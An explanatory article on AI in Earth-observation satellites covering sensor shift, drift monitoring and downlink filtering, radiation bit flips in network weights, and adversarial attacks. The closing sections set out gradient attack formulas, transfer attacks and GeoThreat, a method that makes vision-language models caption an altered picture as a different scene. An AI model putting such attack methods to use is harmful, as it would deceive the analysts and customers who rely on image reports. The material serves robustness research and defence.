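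Part of the problem was that the two sets of pictures measured different quantities. The training pictures recorded reflectance, the share of incoming sunlight that a surface sends back, on a scale from 0 to 1. The available Φsat-2 pictures recorded the amount of light reaching the camera, on a scale from 0 to 4,095. The team divided these values by 4,095, which put them on the same scale but did not convert them to reflectance. When the Sun is low, the same patch of sea sends less light to the camera, although its reflectance may be unchanged. Φsat-2 also resolves details of 4.75 metres, compared with 10 to 60 metres for Sentinel-2. A detector built to flag anything unlike its training pictures will also flag ordinary sea if a different camera makes the sea look unlike those pictures.

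Two copies of the same camera can differ as well. Du and colleagues (2023) list manufacturing irregularities and sensor drift among the causes of shift, along with temperature and lighting. A filter tuned to one satellite in a constellation may therefore need adjusting for another with the same camera. Ageing is the least well measured of these causes. The comparisons in this section are between different sets of images, and none follows a single camera for years.

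Lighting, atmospheric effects and the yearly cycle of vegetation can also substantially change how the same type of land looks (Huang and Hu, 2026, *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*). A model trained on summer pictures may do badly in its first winter and recover in spring. An operator could mistake this for a temporary sensor fault.

Some events are missing from the training data. Before launch, the Φsat-2 software found only 2.8% of the oil-containing patches in simulated pictures. Its camera lacks the shortwave infrared bands that help separate oil from water, and the team wasn't sure that all of its oil labels were right. When the team retrained the software on real pictures, it left oil out and switched off the oil output. An operator who knows the product only as a marine anomaly detector might still expect it to report a spill.

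### Detecting a shift without knowing the right answers

Nobody labels images on board, so a monitor in orbit has to detect unusual inputs rather than count errors. Almansour and Tonguz tested two kinds of shift detector on ResNet-18, in the case where its accuracy had fallen from 98.21% to 84.37%.

Detectors of the first kind judge each picture alone, for example by how confident the network is in its answer. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one. The six detectors scored between 0.71 and 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. When set to correctly identify 95% of one of the two groups, each detector misidentified 83% to 88% of the other, which is too many errors for its results to be acted on.

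The second kind of detector compares a window of 16, 32 or 64 pictures with a reference set. These detectors generally did better than the first kind, and their advantage grew with the size of the window. One statistical test, Cramér–von Mises, detected the shift reliably even with 16 pictures, while another, based on Hellinger distance, often missed it in small windows. Using a window delays detection because the satellite has to collect the pictures first. The researchers timed the detectors on a computer with 62 GB of memory, and the calculation would probably take longer on most spacecraft, which have weaker computers.

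The window detectors' scores also leave out false alarms, because they count only the shifted windows a detector catches. A detector that always raised the alarm would score 100%. This omission matters for satellites, which can pass from desert to ocean within minutes. Sixteen consecutive pictures of the Pacific will differ from almost any training set, so they could set off an alarm even if the model handles all of them correctly.

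### When the filter chooses the evidence

Φsat-2, like its predecessor, discards cloud-covered pictures on board, according to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images*.

*Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such a filter can do damage. It may give important pictures low scores, so they never reach the ground, or give useless pictures high scores, so they fill the downlink. Either way, operators on the ground lose the pictures they need to see what went wrong and retrain the model. An attacker who fooled the filter could cause the same loss on purpose.

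Suppose a satellite takes 1,000 pictures of a disaster area during each pass but can send down only 100. Fifty of the pictures are critical because they show destroyed buildings. The satellite's model has drifted, and it picks 90 pictures, of which 20 are critical. This looks respectable to people on the ground because 22% of the pictures they receive are critical, compared with 5% of all the pictures taken, but nothing they receive shows that the model left out 30 critical pictures.

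The satellite fills the other ten places at random from the 910 pictures the model did not choose. On average, these ten include 10 × 30/910 = 0.33 critical pictures, and the chance that they include none is 71% on any one pass. Over ten similar passes, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 96.6%.

By then the ground team has seen 100 random rejects. If three of them are critical, the best estimate is that the model misses about 27 critical pictures per pass, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 78. A sample this small can show that the filter has a problem, but measuring the size of the problem takes a much larger one.

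If the model had filled the sample's ten places with the same success rate as its other choices, it would have found about 2.2 critical pictures instead of 0.33. The operator therefore gives up roughly two critical pictures per pass to learn about the other 30. That seems a good trade if the model has drifted and a poor one if it hasn't, but the operator can't know which without the sample.

### Orbit-AWARE

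Geng and colleagues propose letting the satellite spend more on such samples when it has reason to doubt its filter. Their architecture, Orbit-AWARE, distinguishes three states:

- Distribution shift means only that the incoming pictures have changed.
- Questioned reliability means that the pictures have changed and the model is also behaving inconsistently, for example by suddenly giving far more pictures a high score.
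- Confirmed degradation requires labels or outside evidence that the model has become less accurate.

Even in normal operation, the satellite keeps some pictures, chosen without the model, in a protected store. It starts keeping more as soon as the model's reliability is in doubt, because the pictures needed to confirm or rule out a problem may be gone by the next radio contact. The ground team labels the pictures it receives and sends back a retrained model, which stays inactive until it passes tests in shadow mode or under restrictions. Fixed rules, rather than the onboard AI agent that helps with diagnosis, determine when the model may control the downlink again.

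The researchers tested this on xBD, a public dataset of satellite pictures taken before and after disasters. They trained a filter on some disasters, then gave it 577 pictures, 130 of them critical, from a Californian fire that was not in the training data. The downlink limit was 10%, or 58 pictures. Orbit-AWARE delivered 40 critical pictures, five (14.3%) more than the 35 delivered by a rule-based system that began sampling uncertain pictures after a drift alarm and a fixed delay. The original filter, unchanged, delivered 32, and a system with access to the true labels delivered 54.

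The researchers built the drift into this offline replay by using the true labels to order the pictures, so that scores fell over time for critical pictures and rose for the others. Real drift might be slower, patchier or harder to spot. The rule-based system also had little time to help, because it reacted only in the 17th of 18 periods, while Orbit-AWARE reacted in the third. With a shorter delay, it might have closed much of the gap.

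The replay also supports the warning about using the link for random pictures. A system that always reserved a fixed share of the link for them delivered only 28 critical pictures, fewer than the filter delivered on its own. Random sampling is still useful because it is meant to find errors that better-targeted methods would miss, but this result is a reason to keep the routine share small.

I find the results on retraining more instructive than the 14.3%. After 48 pictures had reached the ground, Orbit-AWARE rejected a retrained model because it ranked the delivered pictures worse than the old one did. On a separate check that the satellite could not have made, the rejected model was slightly better (an AUROC of 0.651 against 0.631). The system accepted a second model, which scored 0.696, only after the 58th picture. That picture used up the budget, so the new model can't have contributed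 to the 40 deliveries. Although Orbit-AWARE is designed to protect its evidence, it judged new models on the delivered pictures, which were mostly critical ones and not a fair sample. That may be why it misjudged the first retrained model.

### Retraining on the ground

WorldFloods, a flood-mapping payload on D-Orbit's satellite ION-SCV 003, demonstrated the usual cycle of downloading and labelling pictures, retraining on the ground and uploading new weights. Its developers had first trained the model on Sentinel-2 pictures, but according to the 2023 study by Du and colleagues, four pictures from the new camera were enough to retrain it. The developers had also tried histogram matching, which adjusts the brightness of new pictures to match the training set, but settled on retraining.

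ESA planned for something similar on Φsat-2. The companies and institutes that supplied the satellite's applications had trained them on synthetic data, so ESA expected these suppliers to fine-tune them after launch. In a flow chart from ESA's slides, each application's performance is calculated on the ground, and the application is sent for fine-tuning if it falls short.

For the marine software, Szywala and colleagues gave the mission team a list of places where blooms and plumes were likely, mainly river mouths. The researchers retrained the software on 16 real pictures and tested it on eight. The new version found 89% of anomalous patches with no false alarms. But only two of the eight pictures contained anomalies, and the researchers left ambiguous areas out of the score, so the result is no more than encouraging. As of October 2026, they had not uploaded the new version.

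Uploading can be the bottleneck. Over the 256-kilobit link in the earlier example, ResNet50's 94 MB would take about 49 minutes, or five passes. To reduce the upload, Du and colleagues calculated how strongly each weight affects the error on pictures from the new sensor and retrained only the most influential ones. For ResNet50, changing 1% of the weights worked about as well as changing all of them, which cuts the upload to about half a minute, or perhaps a minute once it includes the position of each changed weight. The much smaller CloudScout needed 25% of its weights changed.

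A satellite can also adapt its model without help from the ground. ESA Φ-lab's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS* reports that researchers trained a cloud detector in flight on another D-Orbit mission. Du and colleagues showed on space-grade hardware in the laboratory that a network can adjust itself using unlabelled pictures. One of their methods, Tent, changes some of the network's internal settings to make its answers more confident. This needs no downlink and no human labour, but it can also make the network more confident in wrong answers. To find out whether the adjustment had helped, the operator would still need labelled pictures that the model did not choose.

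## Can radiation change what a neural network computes?

Yes, radiation can change the model by flipping bits in its weights. Most flips do no harm, but those that change an answer often do so without crashing the computer or setting off a warning.

### Upsets and lasting damage

When a proton or a heavier particle passes through a memory chip, it knocks electrons loose along its path. Nearby transistors collect the charge, and the resulting voltage spike can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Engineers call this a single-event upset. The chip still works, and writing the correct value back removes the error.

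Other radiation effects damage the chip itself. Charge builds up in its insulating layers over years and degrades it. A single particle can also cause latch-up, a short circuit that may burn out the chip unless the power is cut quickly. In *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) consider such damage easier to deal with because hardware can detect it, whereas a flipped bit can go unnoticed until it corrupts a result.

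A proton-beam test of Google's Trillium TPU, an AI chip built for data centres, supports this view. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) puts the chip's expected dose at 750 rad (a unit of radiation dose) over five years in low orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium. In the test, the chip's memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rad, and the accumulated dose caused no permanent failures up to 15,000 rad. But the beam made the chip give wrong results long before the dose reached 15,000 rad.

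Estimates of how often bits flip vary widely. Wang and colleagues report that memory chips on the ocean-monitoring satellite JASON-2 had about 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per bit per day. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for low orbit, almost a thousand times lower. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) uses 10⁻⁵ for an older type of chip.

Φ-sat-1's cloud filter was allowed to occupy up to 5 MB, or 40 million bits. About 19 of those bits would flip every day at the JASON-2 rate, and one every 50 days at the lowest rate. JASON-2 flew at 1,336 km, higher than most Earth observation satellites, and some types of memory are far more sensitive than others, so operators need a figure for their own chip and orbit.

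### Where the particle strikes

A bit flip in a weight affects every picture the network processes until someone reloads the weights. A flip in an intermediate value, one of the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, usually spoils only the current inference. A flip in the input data changes one pixel of one picture, which rarely matters to a network that tolerates ordinary camera noise.

Control logic is the part of the chip that decides which calculation comes next. When Tedeschi and colleagues simulated flips there, most of those with a visible effect produced wrong results rather than freezing the chip. A corrupted counter, for example, can end a loop early, so the chip skips part of the calculation and carries on.

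Some spacecraft run neural networks on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged by loading a new configuration. Many FPGAs hold this configuration in ordinary memory, where radiation can flip a bit and alter the circuit that does the calculation. Flash-based FPGAs keep their configuration intact under irradiation, as *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) explains, but bits in the data they are processing can still flip.

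### Which bit flips

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. If E is the number in the exponent bits and F the number in the fraction bits, its value is

± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/2²³)

For a weight of 0.5, E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and F is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit changes E to 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit adds only 0.00000006.

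An 8-bit weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, which the computer multiplies by a fixed scale. With a scale of 1/128, the number 64 represents 0.5.

| Format | Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Sign | −0.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit floating point | Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 32-bit floating point | Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
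| 32-bit floating point | Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 8-bit integer | Highest | −0.5 |
| 8-bit integer | Second highest | 0 |
| 8-bit integer | Lowest | 0.508 |

In the floating-point weight, 31 of the 32 possible flips leave a value between −0.5 and 1, which a large network can often tolerate. The remaining flip changes the weight to 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the network multiplies that by 3, the product is too large for the format and the computer records infinity. Every later sum that includes it is meaningless, whatever the picture shows. Most weights are smaller than 1 in size, so they are vulnerable to a flip of the same bit.

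The worst bit flip in an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 of its 256 steps, or half its range. That is a large error in one weight, but it can't overwhelm the whole network. An 8-bit weight also has a quarter as many bits for particles to hit as a 32-bit one. Flipping any one of three of its eight bits can change this weight by 0.25 or more, compared with ten of the 32 bits in the floating-point version.

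So compressing a model to 8 bits should make it more resistant to upsets. However, the scale factor often stays in floating point, and a flip in its top exponent bit would corrupt every weight that shares it. Errors in 8-bit weights are also harder to detect, because the corrupted value is always one that an uncorrupted weight could have.

Engineers can also compress a network by pruning it, or removing weights that contribute little. This leaves fewer bits that radiation can flip, but it may also remove the redundancy that lets the network tolerate an error in one of the remaining weights. Any compressed model needs new tests, and these should therefore include simulated bit flips.

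### Fault injection and particle beams

Researchers study upsets either by flipping bits in a simulation (fault injection) or by putting real hardware in a particle beam. In a simulation, they know exactly where each fault started, but the results depend on assumptions about what faults look like. A beam produces real faults, but researchers usually can't tell where the particle struck.

Tedeschi and colleagues injected faults into a detailed simulation of an AI accelerator for satellites, a chip specialised for neural networks. They ran 100,000 trials for each of two common types of network layer, with one fault per trial. Without protection, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults silently put a wrong result into memory. This excludes runs that froze, which the researchers counted separately. A result counted as wrong if any number in the layer's output was wrong, and many of these errors would not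 have changed a classifier's final answer.

A neutron-beam test shows how large that difference can be. Agiakatsikas and colleagues (2023), in *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, irradiated a board that ran the image classifier ResNet-50 on an FPGA. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, give the totals for its 5,985 runs:

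- 2,964 runs were entirely correct.
- 2,886 produced wrong numbers but the right class.
- 46 produced the wrong class without a crash.
- 89 crashed.

Fewer than 1% of runs silently gave a wrong class. But a monitor that detected only crashes would have missed these 46 runs, about a third of the 135 that crashed or gave a wrong class.

Memon and colleagues also cite a neutron test by Sabogal and colleagues (2019) in which silent failures made up a much larger share of the total. The board was better protected, which made failures rare, but in 75,527 runs it gave 25 wrong outputs without warning and froze only once.

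Memon and colleagues observed a silent failure in a small commercial board that they had put in a proton beam. The board repeatedly classified ten known pictures, in blocks of 100 answers. In one block, the first 61 answers were right and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the pictures showed a bird. The program was still running, the answers arrived on time, the error log contained nothing relevant and the power readings were normal. A memory test had passed just before the block, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory.

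The run of "bird" answers stopped when the experiment reloaded the chip's configuration and weights on schedule. It is unclear whether the reload cured the fault, because the next block failed to finish. The researchers recorded one other silent failure, with three wrong answers, and seven interruptions that needed anything from a program restart to a power cycle. The two silent failures produced all 42 wrong answers among the 6,200 on record. Records are missing for about a quarter of the completed blocks, so there may have been more errors.

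All nine events happened while a wide beam covered the board's external memory as well as its main chip. The memory, which had no error correction, might have caused them. But the wide-beam runs all came after the narrow-beam ones, so accumulated radiation could also explain the pattern.

Google's estimate of how often radiation would corrupt an inference also depends on how long each error persists. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw about one silent error per 17 rad. At 150 rad a year, that would be one every 41 days, and the host computer would crash roughly every 17 months. They calculate that, at one inference per second, about one in 3 million would go wrong. This assumes that each error spoils one answer. If a corrupted value stayed in use for an hour, it would spoil 3,600 answers, and the error rate would be closer to one in 1,000.

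An upset can matter even when the network names the right object. In NASA's proton test of the SAKURA-I accelerator, a detector sometimes identified objects correctly but with altered confidence scores. This may be harmless if the scores are only displayed, but a satellite that uses them to choose which images to send to Earth could send the wrong ones.

Simulations also often leave out particles that flip several bits at once. *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance* (2026), for example, simulates only one bit flip per inference. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that more than 5% of radiation-induced errors can affect several neighbouring bits. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) tested TPUs with neutrons, protons and heavy ions and found that faults corrupt small rectangular regions, rather than the single bits that conventional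 models assume. A network that tolerates isolated flips in simulation may therefore do worse in a real beam.

### Measurements from orbit

Most measurements from orbit count flipped bits or computer faults rather than a neural network's wrong answers. In *Single-event upset simulation and detection in configuration memory*, Austin, Major and colleagues (2025) describe a fault in FPGA processors that they flew on the International Space Station for 13 months. The fault affected several processor cores at once, despite the design's fourfold redundancy. When they later flipped bits in the configuration memory on the ground, they got similar results.

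Radiation-hardened computers have a better record. Data Device Corporation, which made the computers on ESA's Gaia satellite, reports that they corrected every upset the company analysed, with no effect on the mission. But hardened chips tend to be slow and have little memory, so developers put neural networks on commercial chips.

On 1 October 2026, a satellite that Google built with the company Planet carried four of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, into orbit to measure the effects of radiation and temperature (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). If Google publishes how often the chips give wrong answers, engineers could check whether beam tests correctly predict the error rate in orbit.

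### Error-correcting memory and reloading

Many designs have little protection against radiation. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) reviewed 47 papers, of which 15 discussed radiation and only a few included any defence against upsets.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. A common scheme adds 8 bits to every 64, which takes 12.5% more memory, and can correct one flipped bit in each group or detect two. Doing the same in software for each byte takes five extra bits per byte, or 62.5% more memory, according to Wang and colleagues. Neither version protects numbers while the processor is calculating with them, and either can fail when several bits in one group flip.

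The correction may also be temporary. The main chip on Memon and colleagues' board corrects a value each time a program reads it but leaves the flipped bit in memory. If a second bit in the same group flips later, the chip can no longer correct the value. To prevent this, software has to regularly read through the memory and write the corrected values back, which uses time and power.

Reloading the weights from a protected copy removes accumulated bit flips, but it interrupts the model's work. Between reloads, the model may give wrong answers. Reloading also repairs only the weights, so an error in the operating system stays until a reboot.

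The model could also be tested at regular intervals with a picture whose correct answer is known. Using one inference in every 100 for this would take 1% of the computing time, and would have exposed the run of birds within 100 answers. The test can miss a fault that affects only other kinds of picture. Memon and colleagues recommend such tests but haven't tried them.

### Redundant calculation

With triple redundancy, three copies of a circuit do the same calculation and a voter takes the majority answer. This needs at least three times the circuit area. In one design that Tedeschi and colleagues cite, the time and energy for each inference also roughly tripled. The voter can fail, and three copies that read the same corrupted weights will give the same wrong answer, as *Glass Box at Orbit* points out. Triple redundancy therefore also needs protected memory.

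Tedeschi and colleagues run two copies of most of the calculation. If the copies disagree, the chip has no way to determine which is right, so it repeats that step. The copies run at slightly different times so that one disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both. In their simulation, these measures, together with error-correcting memory and a triplicated controller, cut the share of faults that produced wrong results from about 7% to between 0.20% and 0.25%. Most of the remaining errors came from faults in the voters and the error-correcting circuits.

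The protected design takes up 15% more area. With redundancy on, it does 48% less work per second and 53% less per unit of energy. Operators can switch redundancy off when they need speed more than certainty, and the design then runs only 5% slower than the original. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest using the fast mode for jobs such as cloud filtering and the redundant mode for collision avoidance.

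### Range checks

A range check limits the damage from extreme values. Engineers run the network on ordinary pictures, record the largest value each layer produces, and program the spacecraft to reduce anything larger to that maximum. If a layer normally produces values up to 6, an output of 10³⁸ becomes 6, and the rest of the network may still reach the right answer. The check needs very little computing power.

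Limiting a network's values to their normal range does not correct errors that stay within that range, including many caused by bit flips in 8-bit weights. It can also cut off legitimate values when a new camera or an unusual scene produces larger values than the images used to set the limits, so engineers may need to adjust the limits after launch.

Wang and colleagues combine a similar limit with early exits, which let a network answer before it has run all its layers. In ground tests of image recognition, with upsets simulated on a commercial Nvidia computer of a type already in orbit, this almost eliminated the effect of upsets and made inference 8.4% to 33% faster. If a model steers the spacecraft, a separate check on its commands, known as runtime assurance, can be a last barrier against errors that get past all these protections.

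## How easily can a classifier of satellite images be fooled by altered pixels?

An attacker who can edit the image file and has a copy of the classifier can fool it very easily. In recent tests on public collections of aerial and satellite pictures, such attackers changed almost every correct answer. Attackers without a copy did worse, and their results were much less predictable. The same method changed 12% of answers for one pair of networks and 99% for another. In all these tests, researchers edited stored pictures on ordinary computers, not images on their way from a satellite.

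### Why small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. The simplest classifier to attack multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1 and a positive score s means "cloudy". The attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and the total shift is

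ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

EuroSAT, one of the public collections that Huang and Hu describe, contains 27,000 pictures from Sentinel-2, each 64 × 64 pixels. With all 13 of the satellite's colour bands, a picture has 64 × 64 × 13 = 53,248 inputs. If each input can change by up to ε = 0.01 and the weights have an average size of 0.001, the score can shift by 0.01 × 53,248 × 0.001 = 0.53. That shift would change the label of a clear picture with a score of −0.4 to "cloudy", although no input had changed by more than 1% of its range.

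Random noise of the same size does far less, because the effects of its changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.001, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.001 × √53,248, or about 0.0023, which is 231 times smaller than the shift from the attack. A classifier can therefore pass every test with camera noise and still fail against an attacker, so failing against an attacker doesn't show that it handles ordinary noise badly.

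When its inputs change only slightly, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient gives the rate at which the network's error grows as each input rises, and a computer finds it with the same kind of calculation that it uses in training. An attack uses the gradient to change the picture so that the error increases, whereas training changes the network's weights to reduce the error.

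### One step or many

Let J(x, y) be the network's error on picture x with correct label y. The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, is

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where the sign is +1 or −1 for each input. This assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole step, which is only roughly true. The iterated attack takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

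xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

The attack starts from the original image, and Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Many studies set ε to 16 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel with a brightness of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116.

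Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, compared the two attacks on UC Merced's 21 classes of aerial scenes. The one-step attack changed 44% of the correct answers from the network ResNet50, and the iterated attack changed all of them. Across eight networks, the averages were 65% and more than 99%. (The study gives no pixel limit for these two attacks.)

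Both formulas need the gradient of the network under attack, so the attacker must have a copy of the network. Researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't look inside the network. An attacker who can query it can still send altered pictures and build on those that bring it closer to a mistake. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) uses this approach to design cloud-shaped patterns. A stranger can't normally query a model on a satellite, which leaves the transfer attack, where the attacker makes an adversarial example on another model and hopes that it also fools the real one.

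### The first satellite tests

Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, ran what they believed were the first experiments with adversarial examples on satellite images in visible light. They chose pictures of 66 places from the Functional Map of the World collection, with at least eight views of each place, and used only pictures that their classifier had labelled correctly. They digitally pasted an opaque square, 30 to 50 metres across and made of coloured tiles, into the middle of each scene.

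When Czaja and colleagues designed a 50-metre square using one view of a place, the classifier got 51% of the pictures wrong. When they used four views, it got 67% wrong and gave the specific wrong answer they wanted 53% of the time. They did not limit the squares to small pixel changes because they were considering attackers who alter the ground itself, and thought it implausible that such attackers would make subtle changes across an entire scene.

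Later studies returned to small changes across the whole picture. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*, found that networks trained on the same pictures differed in how vulnerable they were, and that the wrong answers tended to be classes the network already treated as similar to the correct one. Zhuang and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2026. All the networks they attacked mostly labelled pictures of chaparral, a dry shrubland, as "forest". Other errors depended on the network, with ResNet50 tending to answer "golf course" and DenseNet201 "river".

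Early attacks worked poorly on networks other than the one they were made on. *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022), by Xu and Ghamisi, describes an earlier experiment in which altered images made on AlexNet, an older network, fooled AlexNet but mostly failed to fool ResNet and DenseNet. Xu and Ghamisi therefore designed attacks to work on networks the attacker had never seen, and much of the research since then has had the same aim.

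### Transfer attacks on ships and aircraft

An ordinary iterated attack tends to exploit quirks of the network the attacker runs it on, which other networks don't share. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, try to avoid this by calculating each step from 25 varied versions of the picture. To make each version, they rotate, rescale or crop the picture and blend a random rectangle of it half and half with another picture. They then average the gradients. They also penalise fine-grained noise, because networks respond to it differently. Thirty steps take 750 gradient calculations per picture, which an attacker can do in advance on a desktop computer.

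They tested six networks on two collections of Google Earth images, one of 42 kinds of ship and the other, MTARSI, of 20 types of aircraft. They attacked only images that all six networks had classified correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. Aircraft images altered to fool ResNet-50 also changed between 93% and 99% of the answers from four other networks, and 61% from the fifth, Inception-ResNet-v2. Images altered to fool Inception-ResNet-v2 changed only 12% to 24% of the other networks' answers.

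The improvement over older methods is smaller than a comparison with the plain iterated attack suggests. That attack transferred from ResNet-50 to other classifiers at rates of only 5% to 12%, but it was probably a weak version, since it fooled ResNet-50 itself on just 67% of images. A common variant that carries momentum from one step to the next fooled ResNet-50 almost every time and transferred at rates of 22% to 46%.

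An attacker would also have to choose settings without knowing the network under attack. When Liu and colleagues used ResNet-34 as the stand-in, Inception-ResNet-v2 misclassified 47% of pictures without the noise penalty and 75% with a penalty twice as strong as the one they finally chose. But the stronger penalty reduced their success against the other networks.

All six networks were trained on the same images, which probably made transfer easier. A real attacker may not have the operator's training data, but similar data may be easy to get. For example, anyone can download Sentinel-2 images, which the developers for Φ-sat-1 and Φsat-2 used.

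### Fog

Zhuang and colleagues hide the attack in simulated fog. They mix a smooth random pattern with white to make a fog layer, then blend it with the original picture so that the final image is 60% fog and 40% original. They then run 20 iterations on the fog pattern, smoothing it after each one.

The researchers set no limit on how far a pixel may change, but their settings imply one for the small adjustments made to fool the classifier. The pattern makes up 48% of the final image, and each of the 20 steps changes the pattern's pixels by 1 out of 255. Apart from the effect of smoothing, the steps can therefore change a pixel in the final image by at most 9.6 out of 255. The rest of the change is plain fog, and most networks kept more than 90% of their accuracy under plain fog of this density, so the small adjustments must cause most of the errors. The researchers call the attack physically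 plausible, but nobody can arrange real fog pixel by pixel, so an attacker would still have to alter the image file.

When the researchers had full knowledge of the network, the fog changed 96.8% of its correct answers on UC Merced and almost all of them on the larger RESISC45. When they aimed for a particular wrong class on UC Merced, they succeeded slightly more often (97.7%). That is odd, because causing any wrong answer should be at least as easy as causing a chosen one. A success rate applies only to the attack and settings tested, so the network may be more vulnerable to a better attack.

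In a test of transfer, fog made using three networks together changed 52% of five other networks' answers on UC Merced and 84% on RESISC45. The best of seven older methods changed 51% and 76%. The fog leads on UC Merced only because of its result on AlexNet. Without that network, the fog averages 53% and the older method 58%.

The researchers also removed the "cloud" class from RESISC45, so the networks could not label a foggy picture "cloud", which may be the most natural answer. On a satellite with a cloud filter, the filter might remove such a picture before it reached the classifier. That would satisfy an attacker who only wanted to hide something, but plain fog could have the same effect.

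The table gives accuracy before and after some of these attacks. The starting accuracy is 100% where the researchers used only images that the networks had classified correctly. For UC Merced and RESISC45, the accuracy after the attack is calculated from the published success rates, assuming that images the networks had already misclassified stay misclassified.

| Pictures | Attack | Network attacked | Before | After | Source |
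|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional Map of the World | White-box, 50-metre square designed on four views | DenseNet variant | 100% | 32.7% | Czaja and colleagues |
| UC Merced | White-box, one step | ResNet50 | 91.7% | 51.7% | Zhuang and colleagues |
| UC Merced | White-box, iterated | ResNet50 | 91.7% | 0% | Zhuang and colleagues |
| RESISC45 | Fog, made on three other networks | DenseNet201 | 96.2% | 8.4% | Zhuang and colleagues |
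| RESISC45 | Fog, made on three other networks | AlexNet | 90.9% | 23.0% | Zhuang and colleagues |
| MTARSI | At most 16/255, made on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 100% | 0.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| MTARSI | At most 16/255, made on ResNet-50 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 100% | 39.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| MTARSI | At most 16/255, made on Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 76.4% | Liu and colleagues |

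### GeoThreat: making a model describe another picture

Vision-language models answer in sentences, so an attacker can try to control what they report. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) alters a picture step by step until an image encoder gives it numbers similar to those of a target picture that shows something else. It compares the two pictures both as whole scenes and patch by patch, with extra weight on the patches that matter most to the match. The altered picture still looks like the original to a person. In one example, a model described an altered picture of a residential area as parking lots and cars.

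The attacker does not need the victim's encoder. Fu and colleagues used five versions of CLIP, a public image encoder, to make altered pictures, then tested them on six vision-language models. They used 500 pairs of pictures from the UC Merced and SIRI-WHU collections, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255 over 300 steps. A language model then scored how closely the caption for the altered picture matched the caption for the target, from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.5 counted as successes, so a successful caption could still mention things that were really in the picture.

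No caption passed this test before the attack. Afterwards, between 50% and 88% passed, depending on the model and on which collection supplied the target. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5-mini was the least affected, with 50% passing when one collection supplied the target and 71% when the other did.

Using several encoders greatly raised the success rate. An older method succeeded on 2% to 13% of pictures when it used one small version of CLIP, and on 9% to 65% when it used all five encoders. Many vision-language models are built around CLIP or a similar encoder, which probably helps the attack transfer to them. Fu and colleagues didn't test Gemma 3, the model that ran on the satellite YAM-9. Their results are a reason to test it, but they can't be used to estimate how it would perform.

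Training a model specifically on satellite images gave no clear protection. Fu and colleagues found that GeoChat and TeoChat, two such models, resisted attacks somewhat better than general open models when writing captions, but were more vulnerable when choosing a class from a list. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) studied models that compare two images of the same place and report what has changed. The most vulnerable classes varied with the dataset and the model, and errors could spread beyond the image the attacker had altered. Testing one part of such a system therefore doesn't show how robust its final answer is.

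### Why not simply replace the picture?

Pixel attacks require an attacker to edit the image after the camera takes it and before the classifier processes it. If the classifier runs on the satellite, an attacker who can do this has probably broken into the satellite's computers and may be able to change the classifier's answer directly. The attack makes more sense on the ground, where an image may pass through a receiving station, an archive and a reseller before a customer's software classifies it. A dishonest employee at any of these could alter images without access to the customer's software.

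But that employee could also substitute an old picture of the same airfield or paint out the aircraft. This takes no knowledge of neural networks, works against any classifier and can fool human analysts too.

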